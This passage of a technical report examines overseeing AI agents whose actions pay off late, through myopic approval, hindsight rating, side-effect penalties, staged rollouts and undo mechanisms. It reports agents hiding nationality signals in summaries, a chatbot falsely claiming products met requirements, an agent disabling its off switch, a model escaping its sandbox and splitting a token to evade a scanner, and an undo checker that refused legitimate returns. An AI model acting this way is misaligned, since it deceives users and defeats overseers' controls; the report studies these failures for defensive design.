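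$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s)\ge V_\pi(s)$$

in every situation $s$, where $V$ is the expected total reward. The agent has to find only one better action at a time, and people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have come up with themselves. But this guarantee requires exact estimates, which a credit manager doesn't have for a new kind of loan.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect most tricks and correct the reward. They thought it might be worth its drawbacks when even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

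MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge. This is difficult for the lender because setting a cut-off is one short action that affects thousands of loans.

Using results to improve the overseer's estimates can teach the agent to send hidden signals. Farquhar and colleagues used results this way in the loan task. A frozen model, which no longer learned, made the decision from the agent's summary, and the result served as the approval. The agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model acted on it. A prediction market could fail in the same way. If traders noticed the hidden signal, they would correctly predict a high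 reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

Overseers who judge every action are expensive, so Heath tried replacing the overseer in the box task with models that had learned to predict intended behaviour and cheating. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training, 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original work. Because the agent rarely got anything done, it had few chances to cheat, so the experiment doesn't yet show that a learned overseer is safe.

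### Letting raters see simulated consequences

When an AI gives advice, the user is often the overseer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate an AI's answers and the AI learns to get higher ratings. If people rate advice before acting on it, their ratings depend on how well they expect the advice to turn out, and the advice itself can raise those expectations.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters a simulated outcome first. A user, real or simulated, consults a chatbot and makes a decision. A language model then simulates what happens, and the rater judges the advice with that outcome in view. Write $U(s)$ for how well the user fares if the true state of the world is $s$. The difference between the two kinds of rating is then roughly

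$$V_{\text{immediate}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim w}[U(s)],$$

where $b$ is what the user believes after the conversation and $w$ is what the simulator assumes. The chatbot can influence $b$ by exaggerating. It can't influence $w$ if the simulator never sees the conversation.

Liang and colleagues tested this mainly with a chatbot that advised shoppers. The user had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see which of three products met it. The score was −1 for a purchase that missed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product. In training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the user, the rater and the simulator.

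When the small model Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings, its average rating rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the user's actual score fell to −0.71. It had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. Training with simulated hindsight led to a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher user score, 0.18.

The researchers then tested another small model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people, half of whom used each version:

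| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both versions right after their decision, so ordinary ratings would not have shown which gave better advice. However, the study used only ten invented shopping scenarios, and the "outcome" was whether the product had a certain feature, which someone could have looked up immediately.

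### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues also replaced the large simulator with the small model being trained. Its simulations were less accurate, but the user's score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. They argue that errors in the simulation do less harm if the chatbot can't influence them, because training then doesn't reward it for distorting the simulation.

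This protects against persuasion but not against a consistent error. Suppose the lender's simulator uses a 5% default rate for loans with payment-free months, when the real rate is 12%. The agent can't change the simulator's rate, but every time it recommends such a loan, the simulated outcome will look better than the real one, and training will reward the recommendation.

The simulation also has to reach far enough ahead. If the user discounts later results by a factor $\gamma$ per month, results after month $N$ can account for up to a share $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the possible difference between two pieces of advice. A 24-month simulation therefore leaves out at most about 7% of that difference when $\gamma=0.9$, but up to 78% for a more patient user with $\gamma=0.99$.

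Farquhar and colleagues disagree with showing raters what happened. They think it may prevent misleading answers but lets agents learn tricks that span several steps, as happened when they used the frozen model's decisions as approval. They prefer judgements made in advance, combined with other methods to help overseers see through misleading answers. The evidence favours hindsight for a shopping adviser that gives one answer, but the loan experiment is a good reason for caution when an agent takes forty steps before anyone sees a result, especially if the agent can influence what the simulator receives.

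### Penalties for closing off options

Another approach doesn't require anyone to predict whether an action will turn out well. The agent instead pays a penalty for making future states unreachable, since one of them may be needed later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, such as the state if the agent had done nothing. In the simplest version, $R(x;y)$ is 1 if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$ and 0 if it can't. The penalty is the share of all states $\mathcal{S}$ that the agent could have reached from the baseline but no longer can:

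$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\max\left(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\right).$$

The agent receives its normal reward minus $\beta d$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. It can therefore still take a penalized action if the reward is high enough.

An older penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it was the same for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. The new penalty distinguishes them, but sometimes only slightly. Suppose the lender has 4,000 records without backups, and a state is defined by which records still exist. Each deletion halves the number of reachable states, so the penalty for deleting $k$ records is $1-2^{-k}$. That is 0.999 for ten records and almost exactly 1 for all 4,000. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps based on human feedback, but then someone would again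 have to judge what will matter.

The researchers showed in small grid worlds that the choice of baseline can also make an agent behave strangely. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because the starting state becomes unreachable once the customer eats the sushi. A lender's agent could similarly block a former customer's request to erase their data, even though both the customer and the lender want it erased.

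Using a world where the agent never acted as the baseline solves the sushi problem but can lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing. One agent earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of the belt, then put it back so that it would break as it would have without the agent. With this baseline, some versions of the penalty also led the agent to disable its off switch.

To avoid both the sushi and the vase problems, Krakovna and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that one step. They then simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing more, so the comparison includes delayed harm. This worked in the grid worlds, where they had a perfect simulator. A simulator for an approval rule would have to predict 24 months of defaults. Computing the penalty exactly also requires comparing all pairs of states, which is impossible in most real environments.

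*Reversibility-aware reinforcement learning*, a method from 2021, learns from experience which actions are irreversible. If an agent always sees an intact vase before a broken one, something irreversible probably happened in between. The agent can learn this order without human labels and then avoid such actions while exploring or working. Its developers tested it on problems including Sokoban, a puzzle in which a badly pushed box can get stuck permanently. In simple artificial tasks, agents learned to avoid side effects entirely.

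*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises this method for judging reversibility over a fixed period, which hides cases where undoing an action takes a long time. The method also applies a single threshold to every situation, which suits some better than others. The paper's own method keeps a running estimate of reversibility and gives the agent an explicit way to roll back mistakes. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that have to learn without anyone resetting their environment.

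This research mostly concerns agents that learn in games, simulations or robots. For agents that run on language models, *Revisable by Design* assigns each action to a reversibility class and defines a reversibility ratio for whole tasks. It uses the classes to decide what an agent can roll back while it works. A developer could also use them to penalize irreversible actions during training, but would need to classify actions by their consequences. Otherwise, a change to the lender's cut-off would count as reversible even if its consequences were not.

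### From quick tasks to slow ones

Developers could avoid the wait if an agent learned good judgement on tasks with quick results and then applied it to slow ones. The shopping experiment offers some evidence that training can carry over to other subjects. After training only on shopping with simulated hindsight, Llama-3-8B also gave more accurate answers on tests of false or invented claims. Its average accuracy on one set of these tests rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while training with immediate ratings lowered it to 0.43. But the answers to all these questions were already known, so the tests measured honesty on new subjects rather than foresight over longer periods.

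Tasks that finish quickly may leave out the causes of failure that matter most over longer periods. Suppose the lender trains an agent on three-month loans because their results arrive quickly. If 1% of borrowers lose their jobs each month, about 3% do so during a three-month loan and 21% during a 24-month loan. The agent could become very good at spotting people who can't afford their first instalments but learn almost nothing about who is likely to lose their job.

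The lender can test this on old records. It would train the agent only on three-month loans, then have it rank 24-month loans from past years by risk and compare the ranking with the actual defaults. If the agent ranked the loans more accurately than a copy without that training, the lender would have some evidence that the skill carries over from three months to 24, at least for the kinds of borrowers it approved in the past.

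## Releasing an action in stages

Old records cannot show how a new rule works on the kinds of borrowers the lender used to refuse, so the lender has to try it on some new applicants. In a staged rollout, the lender applies the rule to a small share of applicants first and extends it to more only if that group's results are no worse than everyone else's. (All figures about the lender in this section are invented.)

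Software companies often release new versions this way. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, calls the first stage a *canary*, after the birds miners used to detect gas. If a new version fails on 20% of requests but handles only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail. Similarly, the rule with payment-free months would have caused 42 extra defaults over two years instead of 840 if it had been applied to only 5% of cases.

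### A plan for the lender

The lender might proceed as follows:

1. A computer picks 5% of applicants at random, and the new rule decides their applications.
2. The old rule decides all the others, who form the comparison group.
3. The lender records defaults in both groups, along with complaints and late payments.
4. It waits 12 months.
5. It stops the rollout if defaults in the first group exceed those in the comparison group by more than a margin it set in advance.
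6. Otherwise it widens the rule to 20% of applicants, then to 50%, then to everyone, and waits another 12 months after each of the two middle stages.

The comparison group has to run at the same time as the first group. Google advises against comparing results before and after a release, because time itself is one of the biggest sources of change. According to acmqueue (2018), a computing magazine, Google's tool for these comparisons tests only whether the first group is "meaningfully worse" than the comparison group, not whether either is healthy. Google also recommends absolute limits, because a bad release can harm the comparison group too. If borrowers under the new rule kept the lender's collections staff so busy that they neglected other borrowers, defaults would rise in both groups and the difference between them would look small.

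Google suggests using perhaps a dozen metrics at most, ranked by how well they indicate problems users would notice. Limits on these metrics that are too strict stop good releases, and engineers may start to ignore a process that gives many false alarms. A small first stage should rely on the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, and subtler metrics can wait until a larger stage.

The lender should set the stopping rule in advance because a manager who likes the new rule can otherwise keep asking for one more month of data. Checking the results repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the lender tests for a difference at the usual 5% level at five evenly spaced points, it has about a 14% chance of finding one even when the two rules are equally good. It can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

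A smaller first group is not always more cautious. Suppose the new rule raises defaults from 5% to 7%, and the lender wants an 80% chance of detecting this. It needs about 1,300 loans under the new rule if the rule applies to 5% of all loans, or about 1,500 if it applies to 20%. At 1,000 loans a month in total, reaching that number takes 26 months with the 5% share and less than 8 months with the 20% share. The new rule causes about the same number of extra defaults either way, 26 with the smaller share and 30 with the larger.

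Much of the additional harm comes from continuing to lend under the new rule while the last of those loans mature. Over 24 months, this would cause 24 extra defaults at a share of 5% and 96 at 20%. The lender can avoid these defaults by pausing loans under the new rule until the results are in. The larger group then produces results a year and a half sooner than the smaller one, with hardly any more harm.

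### What a clean stage rules out

Some harms should never happen at all, such as a loan to someone who is using a stolen identity. As explained earlier, a clean record of $n$ independent cases excludes, with 95% confidence, only rates above about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For the lender, it means:

| Clean loans | Harm rates they exclude | Time to make them at 5% of lending | Time at full volume |
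|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 | 6 months | 9 days |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | 5 years | 3 months |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | 50 years | 30 months |

The lender also has to follow every loan for the full outcome latency of 24 months, because the victim of a stolen identity may learn of the loan only when a debt collector calls. If the harm is equally likely to come to light in any of those months, 1,200 loans followed for six months provide as much evidence about it as 300 loans followed for all 24, but they provide none if it comes to light only in the second year.

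The lender can also use the rule of three to estimate the risk of widening. After $n$ clean loans, the harm rate could still be $3/n$, so a next stage of $10n$ loans could contain about 30 harmful ones, whatever the value of $n$. A lender that finds 30 stolen identities unacceptable should widen more slowly. A next stage of $2n$ loans, for example, could contain about 6.

### How long the waits take

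With three waits of 12 months, the new rule reaches all applicants after three years. Each wait covers only half the 24-month term of a loan. Waiting the full term each time would take six years.

Google recommends that a canary last at least as long as one unit of work takes to process. That advice is meant for jobs like video encoding, but the lender's unit of work is a loan, so its canary would have to last at least as long as a loan does. Google also strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results. If the lender's agent redesigns the rule every six months, five newer versions will be waiting by the time the first one reaches everyone.

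A staged rollout also costs the lender money if the new rule is better than the old one. Over the three years of waiting, the lender uses the new rule for 5%, then 20%, then 50% of applicants, so it misses 95%, 80% and 50% of the benefit in those years. If the rule would earn an extra 400,000 dollars a year when used for all applicants, the lender forgoes 900,000 dollars in total.

Shorter waits delay the release less but detect only harms that appear quickly. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* recommends holding a canary for a few hours to a day, which is long enough to notice a fivefold increase in crashes, but the sample is too small to detect subtle effects. After a week, the lender would know whether the application form worked and whether customers were complaining, but no borrower would have missed a payment yet. After a few months, it could widen the rule based on late payments,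 if it has reason to trust them as a surrogate outcome for this kind of loan.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

Even an hour's wait would be enough to reveal some software faults. CrowdStrike, a security company, sends two kinds of update to the program it runs on customers' computers. In 2024, it released new versions of the program first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike did not use these stages for the files that define the suspicious behaviour the program looks for, which it used to respond quickly to new threats.

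On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed the Windows machines that loaded it. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, as Doan and Day (2024) reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*. Withdrawing the file protected machines that connected later, but it did not repair those that had already crashed. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1% of the 8.5 million machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed.

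CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why nobody had noticed the fault before. The program supplied 20 values to check against the conditions in each file, but a file could also set a condition for a 21st. Until July, every such file accepted anything in that position, so the program never read the missing value. When one of the new files set a specific condition for it, the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

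CrowdStrike says it released the new files partly because a stress test and four earlier releases of such files had gone well. However, none of those four releases could have triggered the fault, so $n$ was zero for this fault, no matter how many machines had received them. Each new file was a new action that needed its own first stage. Similarly, if an agent has sent 10,000 letters without trouble, that is little evidence that its first letter using a new template will go well.

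CrowdStrike has since introduced stages for these files too. A file that passes its canary tests goes to successively larger groups of machines, with time after each step to collect data. Customers can also decide when and where they receive the files. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report the navigation app Waze's own estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. The other incidents presumably include faults that a small, short test doesn't reveal.

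### Rofecoxib and the 18-month claim

A drug that causes heart attacks can be on sale for years before anyone is sure of the danger. Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, and over 80 million people took it, according to Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. Merck withdrew it after a trial called APPROVe, which tested whether three years of treatment would prevent new polyps in the bowel. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, reported how many patients had suffered heart attacks, strokes and other events that blood clots can cause:

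| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Years of follow-up, all patients together | 3,059 | 3,327 |
| Confirmed events | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |

The risk was 1.92 times as high with rofecoxib (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). An independent board monitored safety, but the trial had no formal stopping rule. It ended about two months early.

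Bresalier and colleagues also wrote that the two groups had similar rates for the first 18 months and differed only afterwards. If the drug does no harm for 18 months, a one-year trial will miss the danger however many patients it includes. If the risk instead rises immediately, more patients can make up for a shorter wait. In that case, at APPROVe's rates, researchers need about 3,450 patient-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so they could follow 1,150 people per group for three years or 3,450 for one.

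The journal retracted the 18-month claim in June 2006. The blog post *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (Errors and Omissions, 2006) quotes the correction. The analysts had used time itself to test whether the drug's relative risk changed over time, although their methods section specified the logarithm of time. With the logarithm, the p-value was 0.07 instead of 0.01, so the change was no longer statistically significant.

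Merck had used the 18-month claim in court to argue that short-term use of Vioxx was safe, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (2006) reported. According to Physician's First Watch (2006), the journal's statistical consultant concluded that the data did not show shorter courses to be safe, but Merck stood by its position. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* still repeats the 18-month figure despite the correction.

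A p-value of 0.07 doesn't prove that the risk rose immediately either. APPROVe recorded only 72 events, too few to show much about when the danger began. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the trial's final analysis, used a slightly different set of events and a longer follow-up. It counted 59 events with rofecoxib and 34 with placebo, and found that the relative risk did not change much over time, which is compatible with an early rise.

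APPROVe led to rofecoxib's withdrawal, but doctors might not have needed such a long trial. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) pooled the randomised trials available by the end of 2000, with 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients. The risk of a heart attack was already 2.3 times as high with rofecoxib, and the relative risk was not clearly higher in longer trials. The paper concludes that the drug should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

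One of those trials had attracted attention in 2000 because patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, another painkiller. The usual explanation at the time was that naproxen protected the heart. A comparison with a placebo would have ruled this out. The lender would have the same problem if it compared two new rules with each other and kept no group under the old rule.

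Moslemzadeh and colleagues looked for the risk in British medical records. They compared patients' use of rofecoxib just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' use of it in earlier periods. This method would have found a significant increase within two years of the drug's launch. Comparing them with other patients would have taken three years. In both analyses, the researchers already knew which drug and which harm to look for. Even so, the results suggest that Merck and the regulators could have learned more from people already taking the drug. A lender should similarly keep combining the results from all its stages, including loans from a stage that showed no problems when it ended.

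### OpenAI's long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how OpenAI staged the use of a model that can work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI first gave limited access to people inside the company and monitored how the model behaved. The company's earlier models had usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

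In one case, the model was working on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the challenge's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the command because it contained a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the command ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. Each step could look acceptable to a reviewer who judged it separately from the others.

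After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use and made several changes:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

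The first stage worked here because, while few people were using the model, it revealed behaviour that OpenAI's tests had missed. The evidence that the repairs work is weaker. All of it comes from OpenAI, and the replay used the kinds of failure that the safeguards were designed to catch. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of sessions since it restored access, so outsiders can't apply the rule of three. For example, 3,000 independent sessions with no serious circumvention would still be consistent with a rate of one in 1,000.

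Limiting the number of users also doesn't limit who can be harmed. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was internal too. The first group in a rollout should therefore include everyone the agent can affect, which may be almost anybody if the agent can reach the internet.

### Where staging doesn't work

Some actions can't be tested on a small scale first. The lender can close one branch and watch what its customers do, but it can't sell 5% of the company to a competitor to see how a complete takeover would go. Other actions can be split into stages, but the result of one stage arrives too late to guide the next. If the agent deletes old records in ten monthly batches, it will have finished long before a former customer disputes a debt and needs one of those records.

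Disclosures are hard to stage because one recipient can pass the information on to everyone else. OpenAI quickly closed the submission that its model had posted on GitHub, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. The submission disclosed a useful training method, but a customer list would have spread just as easily. Google notes that its calculation of the harm from a canary release covers failed requests, not incidents such as a data leak.

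Harms can also depend on scale. Google points out that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a release at a quiet hour may not reveal them. The lender's payment-free months might do little damage while applicants have a 5% chance of getting them. Once every applicant can get them, comparison websites will list the offer, and people who are short of money will apply for it. The first stage can't reveal how those people will repay, because they haven't applied yet.

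Small stages are especially bad at revealing harms that arise from how cases interact. Suppose a loan under the new rule becomes dangerous only when both members of a couple have one, because each counts on the other's income. If the lender picks 5% of applicants at random, the first group will include both members of only 0.25% of couples, or 5 of the 2,000 couples who apply. Assigning whole households or branches to the new rule would reveal this harm, but not one that depends on the whole market.

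The first group can also differ from later ones. A lender that tries its rule on its own employees will learn how it works for people with steady salaries. APPROVe excluded anyone who had had a heart attack in the previous year or a stroke in the previous two years, although doctors could prescribe the drug to such patients. The estimated relative risk was 9.59 among participants with a history of heart or artery disease and 1.58 among the others. The first estimate is based on so few events that its confidence interval runs from 1.36 to 416, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

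The lender can avoid part of this problem by picking its first group at random. But it can pick only from people who apply during the rollout, and those three years may not include a recession.

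## Making actions reversible through undo, compensation and delay

If a recession comes after the rollout, withdrawing the new rule won't undo the loans the lender has already made. (All figures about the lender in this section are invented.) Whether someone can reverse an action often depends on what they did beforehand, such as saving a copy of the data or waiting a day before posting a letter.

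### The basic techniques

A *snapshot* is a copy of a system's state that someone saves before an action and can restore later. A *transaction log* usually takes up less space because it holds only the changes and the values they replaced. The database undoes the changes by restoring those values, working backwards from the latest change.

Databases group changes into *transactions*, which they commit (keep) or roll back (discard) as a whole. Once a transaction is committed, the ordinary rollback command no longer affects it. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that lets agents write to SQLite, a widely used database program. The tool committed every change before it answered the agent, so a later rollback did nothing. To restore the old value, they saved it before the change and wrote it back themselves.

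Some tasks take too long, or involve too many organisations, to run as one transaction. The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed *sagas* for long tasks in 1987. A saga divides the task into steps $T_1,\dots,T_n$ that take effect immediately, and pairs each step with a compensating step $C_i$. If everything goes well up to step $j$ and the next step fails, the system runs

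$$T_1,\ T_2,\ \dots,\ T_j,\ C_j,\ \dots,\ C_2,\ C_1.$$

For example, the lender's agent might reserve the money for a loan, book a courier for the contract and then pay out the loan. If the payment fails, the agent cancels the courier, perhaps for a fee, and releases the money. In the meantime, other people can see these steps and may act on them. If a manager turned down another applicant because the money was already reserved, releasing the money doesn't bring that applicant back.

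The order of the steps matters if one of them has no compensation. Suppose a task has four steps, each of which fails 2% of the time. If the irreversible step comes first, a later step will fail with probability $1-0.98^3$, or about 6%, leaving the irreversible effect in place. Putting the irreversible step last avoids this risk because the other steps have already succeeded by the time it runs.

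*Soft deletion* hides data for a set period before erasing it. A *holding period* delays the action itself so that someone can still cancel it. Both give people time to change their minds, but only soft deletion lets them see the effects of the action while they can still reverse it. If an agent soft-deletes a database that people use, they will soon notice and ask for it back. If the lender holds 10,000 letters for three days, customers can't report mistakes in letters they haven't received, so the delay helps only if someone checks the letters in that time. The lender could also post 100 letters and give the recipients time to call before posting the other 9,900.

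### Saving the old state before an agent acts

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) makes snapshots a general rule for agents. Before the agent overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, separate software saves the old version. The agent can't access these copies, so it can't destroy them along with the original. A user can restore one with a single command.

By default, the software keeps at most 100 snapshots, for up to 30 days. An agent that deletes 4,000 files one by one might push out the first 3,900 snapshots within minutes, assuming the software drops the oldest first. Fokou tested how well the system blocks attacks, but not how well it restores data. Snapshots also can't undo emails or calls to other companies' systems. Fokou recommends that a human approve these beforehand.

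Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use undo to let AI agents repair faults in cloud systems without human help. A repair can easily make a fault worse, so they treat each repair plan as a transaction:

1. The repair agent gets the exclusive right to change the system, and the software records the current state.
2. The agent runs a plan of at most 20 commands. The software puts each change on a stack, together with the earlier state of whatever it changed.
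3. The software measures how severe the fault now is.
4. If the severity hasn't risen, the changes stay. Otherwise, another agent goes through the stack from the top and reverses each change.

The severity of a state $s$ is a weighted sum,

$$\mu(s)=w_1A+w_2V+w_3L,$$

where $A$ is the number of alerts, $V$ the number of broken service commitments and $L$ the number of unhealthy machines. A complete crash counts as infinite. In one example, severity rises from 12 to 18 while the agent moves work off a machine, then falls to 9, so the changes stay. In another, a faulty update raises it from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. Since every plan either ends at or below the severity it started from or gets reversed, the system never ends a plan worse off than when the agents began.

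This guarantee requires every command to have an undo. The software rejects commands that have none and rewrites others, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues tested three versions of repair agents on 13 problems, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With a single attempt, the agents solved 2 problems. When they could retry from the state the failed attempt left, they solved 3. When they undid each failed attempt before retrying, they solved 9. The sample is small, but the difference is large. It also makes sense that repairs work better on a system that earlier attempts haven't damaged further.

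The full version took about 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt. During that time, a plan may shut down a service and restart it. If the software later reverses the plan, that doesn't recover the customer requests that failed in between. The guarantee also requires that the undo restore the old state exactly and that no other agent change the system at the same time.

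Step 3 is the weak point when results appear late. STRATUS measures severity as soon as a plan has finished, so it would keep a bad rule for approving loans, because the rule sets off no alerts on its first day.

### When the instructions change halfway

People also want to undo actions that were right at the time. *Revisable by Design* examines what happens if a user changes the instructions while an agent is working. It sorts actions into four classes and derives what each costs if it conflicts with the new instructions:

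| Class | Example | Cost after a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Creating a file | Running the inverse, usually cheap |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket with a cancellation fee | A cost that no method can avoid |
| Irreversible | A settled payment | The agent cannot fully meet the new instructions |

The principle follows directly from the definitions, but it has a useful consequence. Once an agent has sent an email, only the available tools determine what can still be done about it, however good the model is. A developer who wants a more flexible agent should therefore add ways to cancel and correct actions, or move irreversible steps to the end of a task.

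The paper also proposes a rule for how far to go back. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes everything from that action onward and continues with a new plan. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting from scratch, while wasting 14.6 times fewer steps.

This rule has been proved optimal only among rules that undo everything after some point. Suppose an agent has booked a train and then a restaurant, and the user asks for a later train that still arrives before dinner. The rule cancels the restaurant booking too, although it still works. An agent that cancelled only the train would do better, provided it could tell which later steps depended on the train booking.

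### Searching for an inverse before the action

Software can also ask how someone would undo an action before allowing it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, do this for agents that handle customer service requests. For each tool, a person writes down whether another tool reverses its effect. When the agent proposes an action, the software searches these entries for a sequence of steps that would undo it and scores each step:

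- An exact inverse scores $w$, the person's confidence in the entry, from 0 to 1.
- An inverse that works only under some condition also scores $w$ if the condition currently holds, and 0 if it doesn't.
- A compensation that leaves a loss $\ell$ scores $w(1-\ell)$.
- An action that uses something up, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the software blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. For example, if $w$ is 0.95 and a cancellation loses 10% of the value, the score is 0.855 and the agent can book. If the cancellation loses 20%, the score falls to 0.76 and the software blocks the booking.

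Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. On airline tasks, the average reward of the four weaker models rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. But only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type improved. For one of the stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, the average reward on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The software often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may have been entitled to.

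The gains may have little to do with the search for inverses. In a separate airline experiment, the full version gained 0.080 points, while a restricted version that could find no inverses, and so refused almost everything, gained 0.087. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a benefit beyond general caution, and that task reward doesn't measure how much harm the refusals prevented. The software also never runs the inverse to check whether it works.

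A rule like this would stop the lender's agent from posting any letters, since each one has an effect outside the system. The lender would do better to use the score to decide which actions need a holding period or a person's approval.

### Five classes for an agent's tools

Both uses require someone to classify the tools correctly. Waghmare and Sufi attempted this for 536 tools in *Can You Undo It?*, a November 2026 preprint from Two Much Labs in Singapore. The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to software.

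| Class | Condition | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | The action meets the conditions for exact restoration | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 (3.4%) |
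| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

R1 has the three conditions given at the beginning: there is a full record of the old state, that state can be restored without help, and no outsider has seen the change.

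More than a fifth of the tools are in R4. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, because agents may use harmless tools far more often than dangerous ones.

The labels are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with the help of AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The review was not independent, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved 139 of the ratings in batches that an AI had proposed.

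Disagreement was greatest for R1, the class that matters most to an agent working alone. Sufi rated only one of the 31 tools labelled R1 as R1 and the other 30 as harder to undo. Extrapolating the ratings for each class to all 536 tools would put about 31% in R4 instead of 21.5%. Many differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who was available to reverse it, which tool descriptions often don't specify.

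Even with complete information about the tool, the same action can be reversible in one place and not in another. The researchers typed text into a plain box on a web page, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox brought the text back, but Safari didn't. When they used an editor with formatting instead, all three browsers lost the text.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see when different rules would have asked for approval. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted an attack, such as a hidden instruction to send data to a stranger. The attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could identify the action responsible. They compared two rules:

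| | Harmful actions stopped for approval | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every write | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

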